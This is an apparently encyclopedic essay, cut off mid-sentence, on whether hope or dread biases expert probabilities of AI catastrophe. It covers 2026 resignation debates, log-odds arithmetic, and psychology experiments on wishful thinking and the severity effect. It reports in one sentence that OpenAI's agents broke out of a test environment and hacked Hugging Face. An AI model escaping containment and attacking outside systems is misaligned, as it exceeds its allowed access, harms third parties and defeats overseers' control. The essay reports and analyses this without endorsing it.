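# Motivated optimism and pessimism in expert judgments of AI catastrophe

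## What it means for a probability of AI catastrophe to be motivated

Motivated reasoning occurs when a wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Experts' estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or permanently take control from it range from near zero to near certainty, and people at each end often accuse those at the other of motivated reasoning.

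The accusation reached a very large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned with a post on X. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it rather than fake, and said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added that this "is not a marketing stunt."

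Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Three weeks later Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his own estimate in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and thought that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). The story gave no time frame for his estimate. Both men gave only a minimum, so either could privately believe the chance is 11% or 60%.

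### The charges of motive

Critics replied that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction is also an advertisement, since a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely answer a customer's email. The timing gave the charge some force. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Richard Seymour argued more bluntly, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), that insiders who talk of extinction are announcing the supreme importance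 of their own work and asking for investment to match.

A second version of the argument traces the motive to a movement instead of a company. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon came to the AI industry already convinced of the danger through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can measure and has a wing devoted to preventing catastrophes. Goertzel describes Coxon's resignation as a planned piece of advocacy. Some of his evidence is second-hand (he calls the exact size of one grant to Coxon online gossip), and he acknowledges that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

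In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) uses the same kind of fact to defend concern about AI risk against the charge of financial motive. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so his fear cannot have come from holding shares in either company. It could still have come from his circle of friends, which is roughly Goertzel's point about Coxon, so the two arguments are less opposed than they look.

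Optimists face the opposite charge, that their calm protects their salaries and careers. Alexander makes it parenthetically, noting that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Other critics question a different belief from the belief that disaster is unlikely, namely that it is acceptable to keep building AI while admitting the danger. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, described lab leaders who sign letters about slowing down, then go back to work, convinced that they have no choice. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, thinks that many insiders have found justifications for continuing, and blames a decade of doom talk for making the leading companies richer. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China can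 help to justify pressing ahead. The two beliefs are still related, and someone whose income and professional standing depend on building AI has an obvious reason to hope that the danger is small.

Financial interests are a poor guide to the direction of the supposed motive. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. That equity could give him a motive for either alarm or calm, since fear of AI could benefit shareholders by exciting investors or hurt them by bringing regulation or a halt to training. It is easy to name an interest behind either view, but much harder to test whether that interest moved the estimate.

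### What the number is

An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster on the scale of human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or the death of a large share of humanity. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Amodei's published range of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, while Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human within ten years, so the two are not directly comparable. Time limits can also get lost when forecasts are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's ten-year forecast as "by 2030", which shortens it to four years.

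Even after allowing for such differences, the estimates vary enormously. Scribner's list runs from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has given 99.99%, down to LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, says 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured anything and there are no past extinctions by AI to count.

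A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number, rather than a measured frequency. People often hold credences about one-off events. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. That belief can be well or badly founded even without data on past cases.

The lack of past cases removes the usual check on forecasters, which is calibration. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities forecasters state and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so a single forecast of extinction cannot be checked this way. Researchers therefore turn to people who have earned trust on other questions. Several studies have compared AI specialists' estimates of AI catastrophe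 with those of superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It remains an open question whether skill at predicting elections and prices carries over to an event without precedent.

### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments, gives the standard psychological account. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Both count as motives, so it is not a criticism to say that a forecaster had motives.

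Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one conclusion more attractive. For instance, they tell people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People told this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but the warning helped only if it came before they saw the information. Some biases persisted even when people wanted to be accurate. In one experiment, people who expected to defend their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did, apparently because they thought harder about all the information they were given.

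Directional goals also work through memory and inference. Kunda argues that people try to build a case that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and draw the conclusion they want only if they can build one. What they want to believe influences which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem apt and which new theories they bother to construct. Someone who wants to expect academic success recalls more past successes than failures, and may invent a theory of why people with their personality do well at university. The conclusion feels objective to them because they don't notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion.

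Forecasters can find credible evidence for both optimism and pessimism about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better than weaker ones did. A researcher who has just resigned in protest will find the break-in easy to recall, while one who has just accepted a promotion may think first of the models' improved obedience. Both could defend their resulting probabilities to colleagues without inventing anything. Kunda held that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and with evidence this mixed, people can justify a wide range of estimates.

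Her review also describes the main objection to this idea. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem plausible, even if they had no wish to reach them. The objection applies fully to AI, because people who disagree about the danger also started with different views of the technology.

### Estimate, bias, motive and public statement

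Much of the September argument confused the size of an estimate of AI catastrophe with whether it was biased. Calling an estimate high or low only compares it with other people's estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI ever escapes human control and a 10% chance that such an escape would end in catastrophe, which makes a 1% chance overall. Another gives 80% and 60%, which makes 48%. Both have multiplied correctly. Neither a 1% estimate nor a 50% estimate is biased merely because of its size, and an estimate in between is not more reliable merely because it is moderate.

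An estimate is biased when it differs systematically from what the forecaster's evidence supports. This can happen even when the forecaster doesn't want a particular answer. For example, they might hear a colleague say 30% and adjust too little from that number.

An estimate is motivated if a wish to reach a particular conclusion helped produce it. Such a wish will usually bias the estimate, but not always. A researcher's attachment to a career may lower the estimate while dread raises it, and the two effects may happen to cancel. The estimate would then be about right, but the researcher would still have little reason to trust it, because its accuracy would be a coincidence.

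A person's public statements can differ from their private beliefs even when those beliefs are well formed. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear elsewhere. If so, their interviews are misleading, but their credences may be sound. Companies also publish statements about risk for reasons that have little to do with what anyone believes. For example, American securities rules require a company to disclose risks before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic planned to caution investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

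In its careful form, the sales-pitch charge is about the effect of the warnings. Serazio says the risks can be real while the warnings serve as advertising, "intentional or not". Even if he is right about the advertising, it doesn't follow that 10% is too high. The employees who testified alongside Nanda gave the usual defence, that their fears were sincere and not marketing. That answers a charge of lying but not one of motivated reasoning, because the person Kunda describes is sincere. Likewise, an expert who is calm about the risks may be engaged in motivated reasoning even if nobody is paying them to be calm.

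### Measuring a bias in odds

The effect of a motive is better measured in odds than in percentages, which can mislead because the same bias shifts them by different amounts depending on the starting estimate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). If a bias doubles the odds a person would otherwise give, an estimate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) rises to about 18% (2 to 9), but an estimate of 0.1% (1 to 999) rises only to about 0.2% (2 to 999).

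| Estimate without the bias | Odds | Odds after doubling | Estimate with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | about 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 67% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | about 95% |

A bias that doubles the odds of catastrophe looks about eighty times larger at 10% than at 0.1% when measured in percentage points, though the distortion is identical. Measured in log-odds, the bias is the same size in both cases. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and since taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, doubling the odds always adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.50 for 10%, and from −6.91 to −6.21 for 0.1%.

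Evidence behaves in the same way. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an observation that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise should double the odds of catastrophe. One can therefore write

stated log-odds = log-odds that the evidence supports + b

where b is the bias, positive if it inflates the danger and negative if it shrinks it. Several biases at once simply add, and those of opposite sign offset one another. The equation is a convenience, since nothing guarantees that hope or dread shifts every estimate by the same b. It does make plain why the finished number settles so little: a b of 0.69 and a piece of honest evidence worth 0.69 leave exactly the same mark on it.

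The scale also shows roughly how large a motive's effect would have to be to explain the disagreement. Moving from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111, which is nearly seven doublings. Moving from 10% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% takes more than sixteen. A wish that doubled someone's odds would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it would explain only a small part of the gap between the people now accusing one another.

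## How hope lowers an estimate of danger

Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. In an estimate of AI catastrophe, it would appear as a negative b, which lowers the stated log-odds below what the evidence supports. Psychologists have had trouble demonstrating wishful thinking in numerical probabilities such as p(doom), although most people assume it happens.

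Excessive optimism can arise without any wish. Krizan and Windschitl's review of the experiments, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), gives the example of people who underestimate their risk of a disease because they know too little about what makes someone vulnerable to it. Nor does a match between hopes and forecasts show that the hopes caused the forecasts. In the American election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Their wishes may have shaped their forecasts, but what they knew about the candidates may have shaped both, and some may have come to favour the man they expected to win. If a survey found lower estimates of danger among employees of AI companies, the same explanations would be possible. To isolate the effect of a wish, an experimenter has to create the wish in some people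 or some rounds and not in others.

### Where a wish can act

Krizan and Windschitl divide forecasting into searching for evidence, evaluating it and choosing a response. For example, a researcher at an AI company might have to estimate the chance that a new model will escape human control while hoping that the model is safe.

Hope may first affect which question a researcher asks. People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for cases that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer. A researcher who hopes a model is safe may ask "is this model safe?" rather than "is it dangerous?", and so collect signs of safety rather than signs of danger. Hope can also keep people from looking at all. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, call this strategic ignorance, and cite people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously.

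Hope can also affect when a forecaster stops looking for evidence, since one who finds the evidence unsatisfactory will look for more. Suppose that a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, and that a researcher accepts any all-clear but repeats the test once after an alarm and believes the second result. If the errors are independent, the final result for a dangerous model will be an alarm only 64% of the time. Repeating a test after a surprising result is good practice, and the bias comes entirely from not repeating it after a reassuring one.

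That researcher is also applying a stricter standard of proof to bad news. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people thought a test less valid after doing badly on it, and found a research claim less convincing when it implied something unpleasant about themselves. Ambiguous evidence leaves even more room for hope to affect judgment. A model that behaves well in a safety test may be obedient, or may have recognised the test, and a hopeful observer can settle on the first explanation without ignoring any fact. Bénabou and Tirole describe how people discount a series of inconclusive warning signs and then carry on with their plans unchanged.

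Finally, hope can lower an estimate by distorting memory. In Bénabou and Tirole's formal model, a person who has received bad news may later recall it as good news, as something mixed, or not at all. A person who knows about this tendency can give less weight to their shortage of bad memories, but this only partly corrects the error because they no longer have the original information.

These routes are plausible, but Krizan and Windschitl found little or no research testing whether most of them bias forecasts in particular. Five of the nine mechanisms they list could also make people *less* optimistic about an outcome they want, for instance because bad news has more emotional force when more is at stake.

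### The price of a comforting belief

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, explain why people hold beliefs that mislead them. They suppose that people get pleasure or pain now from what they expect to happen later. Optimism makes people feel better now but worsens their later decisions, since they act on what they believe. In the model, a person's beliefs are the ones that give the highest average well-being over a lifetime, counting both effects. The person adjusts their beliefs automatically, without being aware of it.

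A simplified version, much cruder than theirs, shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports and q the probability that a person comes to believe. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be, and a how much distress the person feels now for each unit of expected harm, so that believing q causes distress of aLq. Finally, let k measure how costly it is to depart from the evidence, both through worse decisions and through the effort of explaining the evidence away. The person settles on the q that minimises

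aLq + (k/2)(q − p)²

The derivative with respect to q is aL + k(q − p). Setting it to zero gives

q = p − aL/k

The belief therefore falls short of the evidence by aL/k, or stops at zero if the formula would take it lower.

Suppose the evidence supports 10%, aL is 0.02 and k is 1. The person then believes 8%. Lowering the belief by the first percentage point reduces distress by 0.0002 and adds only 0.00005 in harm from inaccuracy. The reduction in distress grows in proportion to the distortion, but the harm grows with the square of the distortion, and the two are equal at four points. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in their full model, where a small optimistic bias typically brings a gain that is large compared with the harm, so some distortion is nearly always worthwhile.

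Weaker evidence makes k smaller, because a person can defend more readings of it. Their estimate of the danger falls to 6% if k is 0.5 and to 2% if k is 0.25, though the evidence still supports 10%.

The other part of k, the harm people suffer from their own bad decisions, is also small for most people when the belief is about AI catastrophe. One researcher's private credence hardly affects whether the catastrophe happens. The head of an AI company could do great harm by being wrong, but other people would suffer most of it.

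Taken literally, the formula implies that everyone's estimate of extinction risk should be zero, because extinction is so bad that aL would far exceed k. Yet many experts publish estimates of 10% or more. Either the distress people feel does not grow in proportion to the harm, or something else keeps their estimates from falling to zero.

### Shocks, losses and misread patterns

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested a model of this kind in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore an electrode on one wrist. In each round, they saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Participants' answers did not affect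 the chance of a shock. A correct answer could earn money, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

Someone who took comfort in believing they had seen the harmless pattern would make more mistakes on threatening patterns and fewer on harmless ones, so the researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. The later experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks.

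| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Commoner colour among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
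| 5, gain version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of harmless patterns correctly and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third.

The wishful thinking does not seem to have come from fear simply making people careless. If it had, participants should have done clearly better in rounds without any threat than their average over threatening and harmless patterns. They did 2.7 points better in the second experiment and hardly any better in the fourth. The effect also did not depend on believing that answers could prevent losses. When asked afterwards what had caused the losses, 81% of participants in experiments 2 to 4 answered correctly, and they showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest.

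In all four experiments, the gap widened as the patterns became more ambiguous, which is what the model predicts. With electric shocks, it was about 2.4 points for the patterns that were easiest to identify and about 8 for the hardest.

In the first three experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer as much as 200-fold did not reduce wishful thinking, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. The fourth experiment gave participants up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, long enough to count them. Among those who said they sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant bias.

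The size of the threat also mattered less than the model implies. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 made participants more anxious, but it widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that people do not weigh the comfort of self-deception against its drawbacks, as they do in the model. They propose instead that self-deception has no drawbacks up to a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it. On that account, rewarding accuracy helps only if it leads people to better evidence.

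The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain type of pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Participants showed wishful thinking when they faced losses, but the effect reversed with gains, where they were about 5 points better at spotting the patterns that paid nothing. They may have been hedging, since someone who correctly reports "no gain" still has a chance of the accuracy bonus. The reversal was small and statistically insignificant among people who called themselves risk-seeking, which fits that explanation. If the contrast carried over to AI, fear of extinction would lead a researcher to underestimate the danger more than hope of a large payout from company shares would.

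Participants also differed in how wishfully they thought. Their wishful thinking in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half, and a minority consistently leaned towards the threatening answer. The same fear can therefore bias two forecasters in opposite directions.

### Predictions and probabilities

Earlier experimenters had found much less wishful thinking. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one colour at random. The answers were no higher when that colour won money than when it lost money. In two further experiments, people read stories about rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract. Making one rival more attractive did not make it seem more likely to win, though promising the reader a prize if it won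 had a slight effect. In the last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't. The first group thought such a move no more likely than the second group did.

Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis, which statistically pooled such experiments, found that the result depends on whether people predict an outcome or judge its likelihood. Many of the studies used packs containing some marked cards. Some asked for a yes-or-no prediction of whether the next card would be marked, and others asked how likely that was. In 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable. In nine samples where people judged likelihoods, desirability had almost no effect, averaging 0.01 standard deviations.

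A wish can affect someone's yes-or-no prediction while the belief behind it stays accurate. If half the cards in a pack are marked, "yes" and "no" are equally good predictions of whether a drawn card will be marked, so a person can choose the answer they hope for. Asked for a probability, the same person can still say 50%. The effect on predictions was largest for these evenly divided packs. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, ran five experiments that supported this explanation, which they call biased guessing. The figure of 2.26 therefore describes how often people say yes, and does not mean that a wish more than doubles the odds they assign to an event.

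Biased guessing may also explain some of what Engelmann and colleagues found, since most of their experiments asked for one of two answers and people guess most when a pattern is hard to see. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the bias also appeared in their first experiment when participants reported how confident they were, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest reports. The bias in those reports was small. On average, participants gave a probability of 48.6% that they had seen the threatening pattern, when the true rate was 50%.

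Games of chance may also be a poor guide to AI forecasts because people can work out the right probability from the contents of the pack or jar, which leaves little room for wishes to affect their estimates. Krizan and Windschitl found only a few experiments on less artificial events, such as contests between people. In the five they could pool, with 409 participants, wishes had a small effect on probability judgments, averaging 0.20 standard deviations, and the results varied widely.

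In one pair of these experiments, the experimenter assigned people to two teams and then asked them who would throw a dart closer to the bull's-eye. Each side rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side did. In another, participants stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won. Their hopes affected their estimates only if they had first seen the result of an opening round, so the effect seems to have required some evidence.

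The darts result gives a rough idea of how much hope can shift an estimate. If a ten-point gap means one side says 55% and the other 45%, their estimates are 0.4 apart in log-odds. Forecasters who put AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 10% are 4.7 apart. An effect as large as the one in the darts game would explain less than a tenth of that difference.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that wishes affect which evidence comes to mind but not how people judge a given body of evidence. The claim about what comes to mind fits the contest with the opening round. The claim about judgment is harder to reconcile with Engelmann and colleagues' dot experiment, where people misjudged the evidence even though all of it stayed on the screen. But those who did not count the dots were relying on an impression, which already reflected only some of the evidence. The distinction is useful for judging AI risk because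 a bias in what comes to mind should shrink when someone else assembles the evidence.

### The dispute over good and bad news

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported that people revise their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Participants estimated their chance of suffering various misfortunes, saw how often each one happens to people in general, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their own than when it was higher. A forecaster with this habit would grow steadily calmer about AI even if the good and bad news were evenly balanced. Bénabou and Tirole treat the asymmetry as an established fact and base part of their theory on it.

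Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the method can make unbiased people look optimistic. One problem is how it classifies news as good or bad. Suppose a woman believes that 30% of people get a certain illness and puts her own risk at 20% because she is fitter than most. If she learns that the true figure is 25%, she should lower her own estimate to about 16%. But because 25% is higher than her original 20%, the method would class the figure as bad news and her correct revision as a failure to accept it. The opposite error occurs with people who think their risk is above average, but the two errors do not cancel because people tend to rate their own risks as below average.

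Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that such problems are hard to avoid, and concluded that no robust test of optimistic updating existed yet. They then applied several imperfect methods to five experiments and found no sign of optimistic updating.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017. Garrett (2017) explained on the blog Imperfect Cognitions that they had asked participants to estimate both their own risk and the average person's, so they could define good news relative to either estimate. The asymmetry appeared under both definitions. That answers the objection about labels, but a later result raised a more basic one. In 2022 Jason Burton and three colleagues, including Shah, reported the same asymmetry for life events that are neither good nor bad, so wishful thinking cannot explain the pattern.

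*A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people's belief revisions with those Bayes' rule requires and found widespread conservatism, meaning that people revised less than the evidence warranted. A conservative forecaster will stay too close to their initial view of AI whether the news is alarming or reassuring, so one who starts out calm will stay too calm after alarming news, even if neither hope nor fear influences them. The updating studies are therefore weaker evidence for wishful thinking than the shock and loss experiments, in which the researchers decided which pattern people had reason to fear.

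### Wishful thinking about AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe meets the main conditions under which Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking. The evidence is ambiguous, and the outcome is a harm to fear rather than a reward to miss out on. Experts also have no laborious but certain way to get the right answer, comparable to counting the dots in the experiment.

Feedback is also slow or absent. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect others to check a judgment against the facts. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to hold the forecaster to account. Even frequent feedback may not be enough to curb optimism. *Hope Over Experience*, a study of sports fans' predictions over a season, found that fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks.

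Other features of the case suggest that hope may bias experts' estimates less. Experts usually state their views on AI catastrophe as probabilities, the kind of answer in which experimenters have found the least bias. Many also have to defend their numbers to colleagues who disagree. Some experts can also affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl left out studies in which participants had any control over events, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and may be right to expect a better result. A safety researcher's optimism could likewise rest on a fair estimate of what safety research will achieve.

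These experiments tested volunteers, many of them students or online workers, on small threats that mostly came within seconds or minutes. None tested AI experts on catastrophe. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of their effects depends heavily on context and is unlikely to predict the size in any particular application. Their one comparison with a slow, global danger appeared in a 2022 working-paper version of *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reported that a participant's wishful thinking about the patterns did not correlate with how much that person worried about climate change.

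## How dread changes an estimate of danger

The desire for comfort pushes estimates of extinction risk towards zero, but fear can push them up. A frightened person may take the fear itself as a sign of danger, or may choose a high number to be on the safe side. Either response produces a positive b. Fear can also stop a person from discounting bad news, which may make the estimate more accurate.

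### Judging danger by feeling

People can judge a risk by analysing it or by how they feel about it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) calls reliance on feeling the affect heuristic ("affect" is the psychologists' word for a good or bad feeling about something). Someone who uses it to judge whether nuclear power is dangerous is answering the easier question of whether they like it.

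Evidence that dread changes estimates of danger comes mostly from studies of how people relate risks to benefits. A very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but societies rarely tolerate one that is both dangerous and useless, so risk and benefit should, if anything, be positively correlated. Yet the more benefit people see in a technology, the less risk they tend to see in it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) had 54 students rate 23 technologies and activities, and gave about half the students roughly five seconds per answer. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, as one would expect if people fall back on feelings when they have no time to think.

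In a second experiment, students read a reassuring paragraph about the safety of nuclear power. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not mention benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people and found the same pattern, except that reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. They caution that neither version shows that feelings are the cause. A reader might instead reason that a well-run industry is probably both safe and useful.

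The heuristic could bias estimates of AI catastrophe in either direction. A researcher may rate AI as safer because she loves working with it, and an illustrator may rate it as more dangerous because he has lost work to it, though neither fact bears on whether AI will escape human control. Dread should matter most for hazards like AI catastrophe. In 1987 Paul Slovic used "dread" for the feeling people have about hazards they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Efendic and colleagues cite his work as showing that dread strongly influences how much risk the public perceives and accepts. However, a risk rating can differ from a probability estimate. Someone may give nuclear power nine out of ten for risk because an accident would be terrible, while knowing that one is unlikely.

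Not all bad feelings raise estimates of danger. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and angry people gave optimistic ones, whether the emotion was their own or induced by the experimenters. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and helplessness, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports the same contrast in a survey experiment with 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A simple rule that disliking something makes it seem dangerous cannot explain these results. They also suggest that when someone is both outraged at AI companies and afraid of their products, as is often the case, the outrage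 could lower that person's estimate of danger while the fear raises it.

Excitement, as well as liking, may affect estimates of danger. *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010) reports four studies in which people with a stake in an outcome felt aroused by it and mistook the arousal for a sign that the outcome was likely, whether it was desirable or undesirable. A person who finds AI both thrilling and terrifying might therefore overestimate the chance of catastrophe and, when asked separately, the chance of a golden age.

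### The poisoned orchard

People show the severity effect when they judge a bad outcome more likely because it would be worse. The effect is hard to detect outside the laboratory, because the worst events tend to be rare and people overestimate small probabilities regardless of how bad the outcome is. Radiographers in one study overestimated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather. Harris (2009) points out in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* that the general tendency to overestimate small probabilities would explain both errors without any dread.

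In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) avoided the problem by using a fictional orchard. Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Some read that the bad apples were sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. Everyone saw the same grids, so the correct answers were the same for both groups.

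In all three versions of the experiment, with 73, 100 and 227 participants after exclusions, people gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The effect was small. The test statistics Harris reports imply average gaps of about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points.

People made a larger error that had nothing to do with poison. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, those who thought the bad apples were merely sour still put the chance of a bad tree at 13% on average, perhaps partly because the answer scale moved in steps of 5%. That error multiplied the odds by at least 2.8, while adding another three to five points for poison would multiply them by only 1.3 to 1.5. Dread is therefore only one possible reason an expert might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% when the evidence supports 1%.

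In two further experiments, participants judged whether a bomb from a failing aircraft would hit land or fall harmlessly into a river. The land was either a crowded city or empty fields, but this difference in severity did not affect their estimates. Harris suspected that the orchard experiment had turned out differently because the farmer could still act, by keeping his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nothing anyone thought could stop the bomb from falling.

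To test this, the researchers told 192 people that the apples were poisonous. Some read that the farmer had run out of ways to stop his daughter from playing there. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Those advising on the fence gave estimates about three points higher. A last experiment added the chance to act to a story about falling aircraft debris, but the results were weaker. The predicted interaction between severity and control was not statistically significant, and the thesis reports one follow-up comparison as significant although the test statistic printed beside it is too small to be.

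Harris doubts that fear explains any of this. People usually feel more afraid when they can do nothing, so fear should have raised estimates most when the farmer had no options left, but the opposite happened.

### Erring on the safe side

Harris's own explanation is asymmetric loss, meaning that a mistake in one direction does more harm than a mistake in the other. Weber (1994) had used the idea in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* to explain several kinds of judgment. People who overestimate their risk of skin cancer may have some unnecessary check-ups, while those who underestimate it may die. Weber and Denis Hilton had found that people take "a slight chance" of skin cancer to mean a higher probability than "a slight chance" of an upset stomach, after allowing for how common they think each condition is.

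The size of the resulting shift depends on the costs and on how uncertain the person is. Suppose a forecaster must report a single number r for the risk of catastrophe, and does not know what figure x fuller evidence would support. Each point by which r is too low costs 4, and each point by which it is too high costs 1. Let F(r) be the forecaster's probability that x is no higher than r. Raising r by a small step adds a cost of 1 if x is below r and saves 4 if x is above it. Raising it is therefore worthwhile until

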